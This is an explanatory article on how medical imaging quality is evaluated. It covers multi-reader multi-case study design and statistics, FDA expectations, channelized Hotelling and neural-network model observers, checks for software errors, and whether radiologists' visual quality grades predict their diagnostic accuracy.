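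Readers' performance also changes during a session. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several reader studies in which the time per case fell by 9% to 23% over a session. In the three studies with the longest sessions, sensitivity fell or specificity rose. If every reader saw the new method's images last, these changes would look like an effect of the method, so investigators randomise the order of the cases and vary which method comes first.

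A reader who sees the same case twice may remember it. In a cross-over design, each reader sees half the cases with method A and half with method B, then, after a break called the washout, sees each case with the other method. FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. Gallas and colleagues' readers waited at least 27 days, and half of them waited about seven weeks or more.

There is little evidence that memory causes large errors. Evans and colleagues had radiologists reread cases nine months after the first readings ended, and none reported remembering any. Removing the cases that a radiologist had already seen left the results essentially unchanged. But nine months is much longer than four weeks, and a washout requires little besides time.

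### Better, or not much worse?

A superiority study tests whether a new method is better than the old one. It succeeds when the whole 95% confidence interval for $\Delta$, the new AUC minus the old AUC, lies above zero.

Many imaging studies need to show only that a new method is not much worse than the standard one, for example that a low-dose scan does not reveal much less disease than a standard scan. A non-inferiority study sets a margin $\delta$ for the largest acceptable loss and succeeds when the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above $-\delta$. The claim that deep-learning reconstruction shows liver lesions as well at a reduced dose is a non-inferiority claim.

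The investigators have to set the margin before the study, because almost any result would pass if they could choose it afterwards. Even a margin of 0.05 matters, because a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.85 means that a reader given one diseased and one healthy scan picks the wrong one as diseased 15 times in 100 instead of 10.

Finding no significant difference does not establish non-inferiority. In Gallas and colleagues' five studies, digital mammography scored between 0.005 and 0.047 below film, and none of the differences met their threshold for significance. They were not testing for non-inferiority and set no margin. With a margin of 0.05, digital would have failed in all five studies, because the lower ends of the intervals for the differences ranged from −0.054 to −0.093.

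A careless study, with bored readers, obvious tumours or errors in the reference standard, tends to shrink the difference between methods. This makes it harder to show that a new method is better in a superiority study, but can make it easier to show that the method is not unacceptably worse in a non-inferiority study.

### Why readers and cases are both samples

If four radiologists find more tumours with a new reconstruction method, it may happen to suit those radiologists or to show those patients' tumours well. A hospital wants to know whether the result would hold for other radiologists and other patients, so the analysis has to treat both the radiologists and the patients as samples from larger groups. Studies that do this are called multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) studies.

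Readers can differ greatly. In Gallas and colleagues' studies, individual readers' sensitivity ranged from 40% to 100% and their specificity from below 10% to 80%. If 16 readers each read 100 scans, an analyst can't solve this problem by treating the results as 1,600 independent observations, because a tumour that is hard to see is hard for all 16 readers.

Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, divides the variance of the difference between two AUCs into seven parts. With $N_0$ healthy cases, $N_1$ diseased cases and $N_R$ readers, all of whom read everything,

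$$\text{var}(\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N_0} + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{\sigma_{01}^2}{N_0 N_1} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{N_R} + \frac{\sigma_{0R}^2}{N_0 N_R} + \frac{\sigma_{1R}^2}{N_1 N_R} + \frac{\sigma_{01R}^2}{N_0 N_1 N_R}$$

The terms without $N_R$ come from the cases, because the new method helps more with some patients than with others. The $\sigma_R^2$ term comes from the readers, some of whom gain more than others. The remaining terms arise because a reader may do unusually well or badly on particular patients, perhaps because of training or past experience. Adding readers does not change the case terms, and adding cases does not change the reader term.

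Variation among readers can by itself make a small study too imprecise. Suppose the AUC gain varies across readers with a standard deviation of 0.04. With four readers, the standard error of the average gain is $0.04/\sqrt{4} = 0.02$. The 95% interval is ±0.064, which is 3.18 standard errors either side instead of the usual 1.96, because the standard deviation is estimated from only four readers. With sixteen readers, the standard error is 0.01, the multiplier is 2.13 and the interval is about ±0.021.

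An average gain of 0.05 would therefore be inconclusive with four readers and clear with sixteen, ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of cases. The four readers also could not establish non-inferiority with a margin of 0.05, even if they performed equally well with both methods on average. If the choice of cases contributed a standard error of 0.015, the interval could not be narrower than about ±0.03, however many readers took part.

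### Two ways of doing the analysis

The standard way to separate such sources of variation is the analysis of variance, which needs a measurement for each combination of reader, method and case. An AUC is a single number for all the cases. In 1992 Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz got around this with the jackknife. If $\hat\theta_{ij}$ is reader $j$'s AUC with method $i$ on $n$ cases, and $\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$ is the AUC without case $k$, they give case $k$ the "pseudovalue"

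$$Y_{ijk} = n\hat\theta_{ij} - (n-1)\hat\theta_{ij(k)}$$

A case's pseudovalue reflects how much the case contributes to a reader's AUC. If the AUC is 0.900 on 100 cases and drops to 0.898 without one of them, that case's pseudovalue is 100 × 0.900 − 99 × 0.898, or about 1.10. It is above 0.900 because the case raised the AUC. The method then analyzes the pseudovalues as ordinary measurements in an analysis of variance that treats both readers and cases as random samples.

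Obuchowski and Rockette's method, from 1995, works with the AUCs themselves. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* gives the model as

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \mu + \tau_i + R_j + (\tau R)_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, $\tau_i$ is the effect of the method, $R_j$ is the reader's general skill and $(\tau R)_{ij}$ is how well the method suits that reader. The errors $\epsilon_{ij}$ are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. For $r$ readers, the variance of the difference between two methods works out as

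$$\text{var}(\Delta) = \frac{2}{r}\left[\sigma_{\tau R}^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2 - \text{Cov}_1 + (r-1)(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)\right]$$

$\text{Cov}_1$ is the covariance between errors of the same reader using different methods, $\text{Cov}_2$ that between different readers using the same method, and $\text{Cov}_3$ that between different readers using different methods. A reader's general skill does not appear in the formula because it cancels when the same person uses both methods. Chance variation from the selection of cases also partly cancels, which is why the formula subtracts $\text{Cov}_1$. As $r$ grows, the variance levels off at $2(\text{Cov}_2 - \text{Cov}_3)$, which only more cases can reduce.

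Hillis and colleagues later unified the two methods, as *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* recounts.

Investigators also decide which readers read which cases. In a fully crossed study, every reader reads every case. According to FDA, this gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases. In a split-plot study, each group of readers gets its own group of cases and reads them with both methods. Gallas finds this more efficient for a given number of readings, because a tenth opinion on the same tumour adds less information than a first opinion on a new one. In a comparison of two designs with 20 readers, the standard error of an AUC was 0.041 when everyone read the same 30 cancers, and 0.023 when four groups split 80 cancers, so that each reader read only 20. As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests at least 20 diseased and 20 healthy cases per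 reader, and at least three readers per case.

### Does the laboratory predict the clinic?

Enrichment changes how people search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to experts at work. Over nine months they slipped their 100 mammograms into a hospital's normal screening workload, which raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory, knowing it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory,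 a difference that could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues attribute this mainly to radiologists using a stricter criterion when cancer is rare. A stricter criterion alone doesn't fit the figures very well. By the formula in the previous section, $d'$ was about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.4 in the clinic, and a stricter criterion by itself would have cut false alarms to about 10%. But with only 50 healthy cases, the false-alarm rates are too uncertain to show whether something besides the criterion changed. The laboratory readings also differed from the clinical ones in that no patient's care depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that an experiment changing only prevalence is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer.

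Gallas and colleagues varied prevalence in studies done entirely in the laboratory. All the women had dense breasts. These are the results for digital mammograms in the three studies with a screening-like mix of healthy cases, next to the DMIST results for women with dense breasts.

| Setting | Prevalence of cancer | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DMIST (clinic)** | 0.8% | 57% | 91% | 0.78 |
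| **Laboratory** | 10.6% | 68% | 61% | 0.70 |
| **Laboratory** | 26.6% | 72% | 59% | 0.72 |
| **Laboratory** | 45.6% | 75% | 53% | 0.71 |

In the laboratory, higher prevalence made readers more willing to recall patients, but the AUC barely changed. This is good evidence for using the AUC in enriched studies. However, Gallas and colleagues cite a study by Egglin and Feinstein in which radiologists' AUC for detecting blood clots in the lungs differed between 20% and 60% prevalence.

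The much larger drop in specificity was from 91% in the clinic to 61% in the laboratory. The difference in prevalence probably explains some of it, but the laboratory readers also lacked the women's earlier mammograms, and their decisions had no consequences.

In *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had originally read in the clinic. On average they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and had differed less from one another there. Evans and colleagues' radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, so the direction of the difference varies between studies. Sensitivity and specificity measured in the laboratory are poor predictors of their values in a hospital.

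A comparison between two methods might still hold up if the laboratory affects both equally, but none of the five laboratory studies reproduced DMIST's result for women with dense breasts. DMIST had found a large advantage for digital mammography, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.68 for film. The laboratory studies all leaned slightly towards film, even though the readers had far more recent experience with digital images. Gallas and colleagues attributed the discrepancy to differences in image processing and statistics. The original processing software was no longer available and the monitors were uncalibrated. DMIST had pooled scores from different readers and ignored the variation between them, so its result was less certain than it seemed. The laboratory studies agreed well with one another, but they don't establish that a reader study gives the same answer as a clinical trial.

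### What the FDA asks for

Federal regulations require makers of "medical image analyzers", a category that includes software for marking breast cancers on mammograms, to show that the product improves readers' performance. The FDA's nonbinding 2022 guidance recommends a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, normally with unaided reading as the comparison, and a protocol that states the hypothesis, analysis and success criteria in advance. It also recommends readers who resemble the intended users, confidence intervals that account for variation among readers and cases, and results broken down by factors such as lesion size and scanner. It sets no standard margin or number of readers, but asks companies to justify their sample sizes. The guidance excludes most basic image-processing products, apparently including much reconstruction and denoising software.

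For generative AI, FDA has so far only asked questions. Its discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 2026) invited comments until 19 October and states that it is not guidance, even in draft. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, the options for clinical testing include clinicians' judgement and prospective studies, depending on the device and its risks. FDA also asks whether independent organisations could run some of the tests.

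FDA has resisted loosening the rules for existing radiology software. In October 2025 it received a petition to exempt several types from review before sale, and it refused on 1 April 2026 (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). Carey describes the agency's reasons in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. For one type of product, FDA had put every application over several years on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice harmful software changes by looking at the images. FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis.

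## Can a mathematical observer stand in for a radiologist?

A physicist setting up a CT protocol has to choose a dose, a slice thickness, a reconstruction method and its strength. Five options for each make 625 combinations. Gallas's rules of thumb call for at least three readers and 40 cases per reader study, so testing one combination would take at least 120 readings, and testing all of them would take at least 75,000. Nobody could scan the same patients 625 times either. Physicists therefore scan phantoms and often use model observers, which are algorithms that perform the detection task in place of radiologists. *Predicting the quality of digital mammography from the perspective of detectability* used a model observer on 3.7 million small regions cut from mammograms.

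The right model depends on the purpose. Designers of scanner hardware want a model that uses all the information in the data, because later processing can't recover what the scanner failed to record. Anyone choosing a reconstruction method for radiologists needs a model that misses the same lesions radiologists do.

### The best possible observer

Let $g$ be the list of pixel values in an image, $H_1$ the hypothesis that a lesion is present and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it is absent. The ideal observer bases its decision on the likelihood ratio

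$$\Lambda(g) = \frac{p(g \mid H_1)}{p(g \mid H_0)}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the image would be with a lesion than without one. The ideal observer reports a lesion when this ratio exceeds its criterion.

No other observer can do better than the ideal observer with the same data. Suppose an observer has a fixed false-alarm rate. Each image $g$ that it calls diseased adds to its hit rate in proportion to $p(g \mid H_1)$ and to its false-alarm rate in proportion to $p(g \mid H_0)$. It gets the most hits by choosing the images with the highest ratio of the first to the second, which is $\Lambda$. The ideal observer does this, so its ROC curve is at least as high as any other observer's at every point.

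Nobody knows $p(g \mid H_0)$ for real patients, because it would have to give the probability of every possible image of a healthy liver.

### A template for correlated noise

The Hotelling observer multiplies each pixel of an image $g$ by a weight and adds up the results, $t = w^{T}g$. The list of weights $w$ is called the template. The best template depends only on the signal $\Delta s$ and the covariance matrix $K$. The signal is the average image with the lesion minus the average image without it. The covariance matrix describes how much each pixel varies from image to image and how strongly each pair of pixels varies together.

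The lesion shifts the average of $t$ by $w^{T}\Delta s$, and the variance of $t$ is $w^{T}Kw$. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{(w^{T}\Delta s)^2}{w^{T}Kw}$$

The template that makes this as large as possible is $w = K^{-1}\Delta s$. Substituting it gives

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \Delta s^{T}K^{-1}\Delta s$$

If the pixel values are normally distributed with the same $K$ in both groups, the logarithm of $\Lambda$ is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the Hotelling observer is the ideal observer. Its SNR then equals its $d'$, which converts to an AUC as before.

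A two-pixel image shows what $K^{-1}$ does. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of 10 HU, and the lesion adds 10 HU either to pixel 1 alone or to both pixels. The noise in the two pixels is either independent or has a correlation of 0.8, which means that when one pixel is too bright, the other usually is too.

| Lesion | Noise correlation | Best template (rescaled) | SNR | AUC |
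|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel 1 only** | 0 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| **Pixel 1 only** | 0.8 | (1, −0.8) | 1.67 | 0.88 |
| **Both pixels** | 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| **Both pixels** | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 1.05 | 0.77 |

When the lesion occupies only pixel 1 and the noise is correlated, pixel 2 contains much of the same noise but no lesion. Subtracting 80% of pixel 2's value from pixel 1 cancels the shared noise and leaves the lesion intact. When the lesion covers both pixels, subtraction would remove the lesion too, so the observer has to add the pixels, and correlated noise doesn't average out well. The correlation therefore makes the small lesion easier to detect and the large one harder, although the standard deviation of the noise doesn't change. Denoising usually changes both $\Delta s$ and $K$, so a lower standard deviation alone doesn't show whether a lesion has become easier to find.

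Undoing the correlation in this way is called prewhitening. A non-prewhitening observer uses $\Delta s$ as its template, so for the small lesion in correlated noise, it would ignore pixel 2 and score 1.00 instead of 1.67.

### Making the model see like a person

People may not be good at prewhitening. Myers, Barrett and colleagues (1985), in *Is ideal-observer signal-to-noise ratio a good predictor of human performance?*, tested this with images that had different noise textures but on which the ideal observer would perform equally well. Lin and Gifford (2026), in *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task*, cite a companion paper by Myers's team as a case where the ideal observer failed to predict human performance.

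Vision scientists think the human visual system analyses a scene through a limited number of channels, each sensitive to detail of a particular coarseness. Yao and Barrett built this into the Hotelling observer in *Predicting human performance by a channelized Hotelling observer model* (1992), to predict how well people find a known signal in noise that filtering has correlated. Their channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) reduces the image to one number per channel, then applies the Hotelling formula to those numbers. It can give a whole channel more or less weight, but it can't correct for correlations within a channel. On a uniform background with filtered noise, it behaves approximately like a non-prewhitening observer.

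Racine, Ryckx and colleagues (2018), in *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT*, used ten channels of a common kind. Channel $j$ responds to spatial frequency $\rho$ (how fine the detail is) with strength

$$C_j(\rho) = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\rho/Q\sigma_j\right)^2} - e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\rho/\sigma_j\right)^2}$$

where $Q$ is 1.67 and each $\sigma_j$ is 1.4 times the one before. Both terms equal 1 when $\rho = 0$, so the channels ignore overall brightness. At higher frequencies the response rises to a peak and falls away again, and each successive channel peaks at a finer level of detail.

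Channels also make the calculation feasible. A 512 × 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so its covariance matrix has about 69 billion entries, while the covariance matrix for ten channels has only 100.

A CHO often still outperforms people, so investigators add internal noise, a random number that makes the model's response to the same image vary, as a person's does. If internal noise adds variance $\sigma_{\text{int}}^2$ to the variance $\sigma^2$ that comes from the images, it multiplies $d'$ by $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_{\text{int}}^2}$. When the two variances are equal, a $d'$ of 2 falls to 1.41.

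Investigators set the model's internal noise to match human results, so any agreement on overall performance is partly built in. A better test is whether the model still matches people when the dose, lesion or reconstruction changes. According to *CT metal artifact reduction algorithms*, the FDA does not tell manufacturers which model observer or channels to use for claims about CT performance, but the choice should be motivated by human performance.

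### Agreement with human readers

The evidence for the CHO is strongest for simple phantoms. In *Prediction of human observer performance in a 2-alternative forced choice low-contrast detection* (2013), researchers at the Mayo Clinic scanned a water-filled torso containing rods 3, 5 and 9 mm wide, each 15 HU darker than the water. They scanned it 100 times at each of five doses, then removed the rods and repeated the scans. Four medical physicists and a CHO with 60 channels each made 2,100 forced choices between an image with a rod and one without. The correlation between the model's and the physicists' scores was 0.986 for filtered back projection (FBP) and 0.985 for an iterative method, although the confidence interval for the iterative method was wide (0.863 to 0.998). The scores differed by an average of 1.0% for FBP and 2.1% for the iterative method.

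The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because tube output varied eightfold and rod width threefold, and almost any sensible measure of detectability would rise across that range. The small average differences are better evidence, as is the finding that the model worked with two reconstruction methods.

In *Correlation between model observer and human observer performance in CT imaging* (2013), the Mayo researchers then moved the rods to random positions within small regions of the image. Three trained observers marked where they thought each rod was. For both rod sizes, the model and the average observer ranked the four doses in the same order, whether or not the analysis took location into account. This agreement is weak support on its own, since any two observers who improve with dose would produce the same ranking. The model's AUCs were also close to the human averages,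 although this model did include internal noise.

### Sixty-eight scanners

These models make large studies possible, such as one by Racine and colleagues. They took a phantom of the abdomen to 62 Swiss centres and scanned it on 68 CT scanners, using each centre's own settings for finding liver lesions. The phantom represented a 50 kg patient, or one of about 90 or 120 kg when fitted with removable rings. The task was to detect a 5 mm sphere that differed from its surroundings by 20 HU. For each scanner and phantom size, the CHO scored 40 images with the sphere and 90 without. A single radiologist would have needed 26,520 readings to do the same.

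| Phantom | Median dose (mGy) | Range of doses (mGy) | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small** | 5.8 | 2.3–18.7 | 0.96 |
| **Medium** | 10.5 | 5.5–34.2 | 0.90 |
| **Large** | 16.3 | 8.6–34.2 | 0.83 |

Scanners raised the dose for larger patients, but not by enough to keep the lesion equally detectable. For the large phantom, almost a quarter of the centres had an AUC below 0.80. Some centres got poor results despite a high dose because they used slices 5 mm thick, which blend a 5 mm lesion with the tissue above and below it. A centre's performance with one phantom size correlated only weakly to moderately with its performance with another (0.33 to 0.58).

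Swiss authorities publish reference doses to discourage unnecessary radiation. Racine and colleagues argue that reference doses alone can't ensure adequate images, because similar doses on different scanners gave very different detectability. Their evidence is good, since it depends on comparing scanners and not on the exact AUCs. Those AUCs would probably differ for radiologists, because the phantom was uniform, contained no injected contrast agent and represented a heavy patient as pure muscle, and the model observer had no internal noise.

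### Searching, anatomy and nonlinear processing

A standard CHO examines one known location, but a radiologist has to search, so noise can be mistaken for a lesion in many more places. A lesion with a $d'$ of 2 gives an AUC of 0.92 at a known location. If an image without a lesion has 100 independent locations to check, the strongest response from noise alone averages about 2.5, more than the lesion's average of 2.

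Lin and Gifford model search in two stages. Their model observer first selects conspicuous locations, then examines only those, and it discards any image feature that falls below a threshold. They compared it with four volunteers, students and faculty at the University of Houston, who looked for a faint blob in simulated images with lumpy backgrounds. A prewhitening version without thresholds matched the volunteers well only for the sharper, noisier images. Using different features for the two stages brought the model closer to human performance. Since the volunteers were not radiologists and the images were not medical, it remains to be seen whether the method works in a clinic. Another approach imitates the eye, which sees fine detail only at the centre of gaze. *A foveated channelized Hotelling observer model extended to anatomical liver CT images* (Evans, Abbey and colleagues, 2024) reports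 that such models have predicted human search in simulated 3D images more accurately than standard ones.

*Channelized Hotelling observer correlation with human observers for low-contrast detection* (Ba, Abbey and colleagues, 2019) compared a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO) with three human observers at detecting artificial lesions inserted into patients' liver scans and scans of a uniform phantom. The CHO's scores correlated well with the humans', but the CHO tended to do better on the phantom than on livers, while the humans showed no significant difference. A phantom test scored by a CHO may therefore overstate image quality in real anatomy. With only three human observers, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in their performance.

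The most worrying failures involve deep-learning reconstruction (DLR). The formulas for $d'$ often take the image's sharpness and noise texture as inputs and assume that the reconstruction treats faint and prominent structures alike, which a neural network may not do. In *Correlation of Automated in Vivo Image Quality With Radiologist's Performance*, Zarei, Ria and colleagues (2026) calculated $d'$ automatically from scans of 51 patients and compared it with how accurately three radiologists judged whether 161 liver lesions were malignant. The patients had one scan at standard dose, reconstructed with FBP, and one at a 65% lower dose, reconstructed with DLR.

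| Lesion size | Accuracy, FBP | Accuracy, DLR | $d'$, FBP | $d'$, DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up to 6 mm** | 48% | 35% | 1.07 | 1.43 |
| **6–10 mm** | 92% | 78% | 2.96 | 3.81 |
| **Over 10 mm** | 96% | 96% | 6.08 | 7.98 |

For small lesions, $d'$ rose by 34% while the radiologists' accuracy fell by 26%. A hospital relying on $d'$ would have concluded that the low-dose images were better.

Zarei and colleagues corrected the index by letting the internal noise vary with spatial frequency. No single setting worked for both reconstructions, so they gave each its own, chosen to fit the same radiologists' readings they were trying to predict. The corrected index falls when accuracy falls, but it hasn't passed an independent test. If every new algorithm needs its own setting, each will also need a reader study, which the model was supposed to replace.

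The phantom study *Efficient evaluation of low contrast detectability* (2022) used a CHO and found that a commercial DLR product improved detectability over FBP and iterative reconstruction at routine doses, enough to allow a dose up to 27.5% lower than with FBP. This doesn't contradict the radiologists' results, which concerned a far larger reduction of 65%. The problem in Zarei and colleagues' study is that the usual $d'$ did not show that the dose had gone too low.

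### Too few training images

A model observer has to estimate $K$, and often $\Delta s$, from sample images. With few samples, the template partly fits random noise in those images. For normally distributed data with $p$ channels, using a $K$ estimated from $n$ images in the SNR² formula inflates the result by an average factor of $(n-1)/(n-p-2)$, even if $\Delta s$ is known exactly. With 100 images and ten channels, the inflation is about 12%. With 50 channels, the estimated SNR² is on average about twice the true value.

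Testing the model on new images removes this bias, but the imperfect template then does worse than the true one would. To limit overfitting, Racine and colleagues calculated the lesion's shape instead of estimating it from scans. Lin and Gifford's thresholds also help. Their model gave stable results after training on 200 images, compared with 600 without the thresholds.

### Neural networks as observers

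A neural network can learn the likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ without an explicit formula for the probability of an image. Suppose it trains on equal numbers of images with and without lesions to estimate the probability that a lesion is present. The best possible estimate is $\Lambda/(1+\Lambda)$, which ranks images in the same order as $\Lambda$. A good enough network therefore approximates the ideal observer.

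*A Hybrid Approach for Approximating the Ideal Observer for Joint Signal Detection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extended this to tasks in which the observer must also estimate a property of the lesion, such as its position. They combined a neural network with a random-sampling method and checked the result against an exact solution where one existed. The sampling requires a mathematical description of how backgrounds vary, which is available for simulated lumpy backgrounds but not for images of patients.

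A network that isn't ideal can be useful too. *Observer-Usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* uses such networks to measure how much of an image's information a specified family of observers can use. If $Y$ is the truth about the lesion, $X$ the image and $\mathcal{V}$ the family,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the image, which is 1 bit if half the images contain a lesion. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for the best observer in the family. If that observer always assigns 90% probability to the correct answer, 0.15 bits remain and the image provides 0.85 bits. If it always assigns only 60%, the image provides 0.26 bits. The AUC is 1 in both cases, because every diseased image still ranks above every healthy one. The new measure can therefore distinguish images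 even when the AUC is already at its maximum.

The researchers used brain MRI scans of 1,113 healthy adults. They added faint artificial spots to some slices, degraded all the slices to resemble the output of a cheaper, weaker scanner, and trained a network to restore them. In one setting, restoration raised PSNR from 15.7 to 30.0 decibels and SSIM from 0.43 to 0.89. Small observer networks then detected the spots better in the restored images than in the degraded ones. Larger observer networks did better with the degraded images, which suggests that restoration had removed information that only the larger networks could use. In a harder task, telling apart slices with no spot, one spot or two, restoration helped observers of nearly every size.

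The experiment included no human readers, so it doesn't show which of these networks a radiologist would resemble. A network trained to find lesions can learn cues that people never notice, so its success doesn't establish that a radiologist would see the lesion. A network may also fail because it was poorly trained.

### Errors in the software

A programming mistake can make even a well-chosen model give a wrong answer. Ba, Yu and colleagues (2018) had laboratories compare their CHO calculations because the field lacked standard methods and trust in the software was not well established.

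In *Error Injection in Task-Based Image Quality Pipelines* (2026), Shuji Yamamoto deliberately put six defects into working software that calculates $d'$. Three were mistakes that Yamamoto had already found in the code, which a language model had helped to draft. The worst defect, leaving out the pixel area, made $d'$ wrong by up to 90%. Three of the six never changed $d'$ by more than 5%.

Most software of this kind has a regression test, which reruns the program and checks that the output matches a stored result. This test caught none of the six defects, because the stored result came from the defective program. Yamamoto also tried checks based on mathematical identities, which caught three defects. For example, the noise power at all spatial frequencies must add up to the variance of the pixels. Checks against artificial test images, for which a formula gives the right answer, caught five.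 Together, the two kinds of check caught all six.

The identities also work on patient scans because they don't require knowing the right answer. Without the other checks, which do require it, three of the defects went unnoticed, including one that made $d'$ wrong by up to 69%.

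## Do experts' quality ratings predict how well they diagnose?

Reader studies are expensive, and model observers can mislead when a reconstruction method is new, so hospitals often ask radiologists how good the images look. These ratings would be a good substitute if they rose and fell with diagnostic performance. In some of the few studies that measured both, ratings ranked the images in roughly the same order as performance did, but in others radiologists clearly preferred some images although their performance did not measurably change.

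### Asking about quality

Two radiologists who both give an image 3 out of 5 may be judging different features. Visual grading analysis (VGA) reduces this problem by asking about named anatomical structures. In one version, described in *Comparison of two methods for evaluation of the image quality* (Tingberg, Herrmann and colleagues, 2000), readers compare each structure with the same structure in a reference image. Readers can also grade an image on its own. *The use of reference image criteria in X-ray diagnostics* (Almén, Tingberg and colleagues, 2004) used both approaches on X-rays of the lower spine. When readers judged an image alone, the criteria were six anatomical details. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), investigators often take their criteria from European Commission guidelines and use a four- or five-step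 scale.

The alternative is to show two images side by side and ask which is better. The answer can depend heavily on whether the reader may call it a tie. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality*, Gur, Rubin and colleagues (1997) showed three radiologists 140 pairs of chest X-rays. One image in each pair had been compressed to about a sixtieth of its original size. The radiologists judged which was better for deciding whether specific abnormalities were present. On a five-category scale, they called the two images comparable 88.5% of the time. When they had to pick one, they chose the uncompressed image 66.8% of the time, about what you would expect if they saw a difference in a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest.

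Good, Gur and colleagues (1994) found the same pattern with chest images printed at two resolutions. Radiologists regarded the prints as comparable but picked the higher-resolution one as sharper 83% of the time.

Radiologists can see a difference between images and still think it doesn't matter for diagnosis. A forced choice records only that they saw the difference. Reward models learn from the same kind of comparison, so a slight preference and an important one can look alike in their training data.

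### An ROC curve without the truth

Grades are ordered, but the step from 2 to 3 may be larger than the step from 4 to 5, so an average grade is hard to interpret. In 2007 Magnus Båth and Lars Gunnar Månsson introduced visual grading characteristics (VGC) analysis, which uses only the order of the grades. It plots a curve like the ROC curve, but with the new method's grades in place of the diseased patients' ratings and the reference method's grades in place of the healthy patients' ratings.

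Suppose readers give 100 grades to each method.

| Grade | Reference method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 10% | 25% |
| **4 or above** | 40% | 65% |
| **3 or above** | 80% | 90% |
| **2 or above** | 95% | 98% |
| **1 or above** | 100% | 100% |

Plotting the last column against the middle one and joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.65 under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen grade for the new method is better than a randomly chosen grade for the reference method, with ties counting as half.

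An area of 0.5 under the VGC curve means that readers rated the two methods equally on average. In ROC analysis, 0.5 would mean the readers were guessing, but investigators using VGC to test a lower radiation dose hope for this result. The VGC calculation doesn't use patients' diagnoses, so if a new method erased small tumours but made the rest of the liver look crisper, the area would probably go up.

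The statistics also need care. *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software* describes a program that calculates the area under the curve for each reader and then averages the results, so it doesn't matter if some readers grade more harshly than others. The program also accounts for pairing, where both methods produce images of the same patients, whereas ordinary ROC software assumes the two sets of images are independent. For chest X-rays of premature babies at two doses, its confidence intervals were on average a third narrower than those from ROC software, with readers treated as a random sample. But in simulations with few cases, its simplest way of calculating the area too often found differences when none existed.

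Investigators still use VGC to decide on doses. *Can the current radiation dose, in chest tomosynthesis, be reduced* (2026) applies it to a technique that builds slices of the chest from X-rays taken at several angles. The readers graded features such as how clearly a tumour's edge stood out. Grading these features is closer to diagnosis than grading normal anatomy, but a grade for a visible tumour still doesn't measure how many tumours a reader would find.

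### Evidence that ratings follow performance

In *Comparison of two methods for evaluating image quality of chest radiographs*, Sund, Herrmann and colleagues (2000) found that visual grading and ROC analysis ranked three sets of chest X-rays in the same order. They called this encouraging but noted that three sets are too few to establish a strong correlation. Three sets can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated measures would give the same order one time in six.

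In *Evaluation of lumbar spine images with added pathology*, Tingberg, Herrmann and colleagues (2000) reported a linear correlation between visual grading and the detection of lesions added to spine X-rays. They concluded that visual grading, the simpler method, was good enough for evaluating clinical images.

*Validation of a candidate instrument to assess image quality in digital mammography* (Boita, van Engen and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct test in mammography. Fourteen breast radiologists from five countries read 80 cases (40 cancers, 20 benign findings and 20 normal) at four levels of image quality. Eight of the radiologists and seven physicists then graded 25 of the images. Boita and colleagues used a partial AUC, which covers only part of the ROC curve, so the values are far below those of an ordinary AUC.

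| Quality level | Partial AUC | Visual grading score |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.070 | 6.77 |
| **2** | 0.066 | 6.15 |
| **3** | 0.061 | 5.82 |
| **4** | 0.062 | 5.37 |

Boita and colleagues concluded that the grades correlated with the ROC results and that radiologists, radiographers and physicists could all use the grading instrument. The physicists' scores differed from the radiologists' by about 10% on average. But neither method detected large differences between the levels, and the two worst levels swap places when ranked by AUC. By my calculation from the table, the correlation is about 0.91, but with only four data points it would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The results are therefore weak evidence of a useful relationship between grades and detection.

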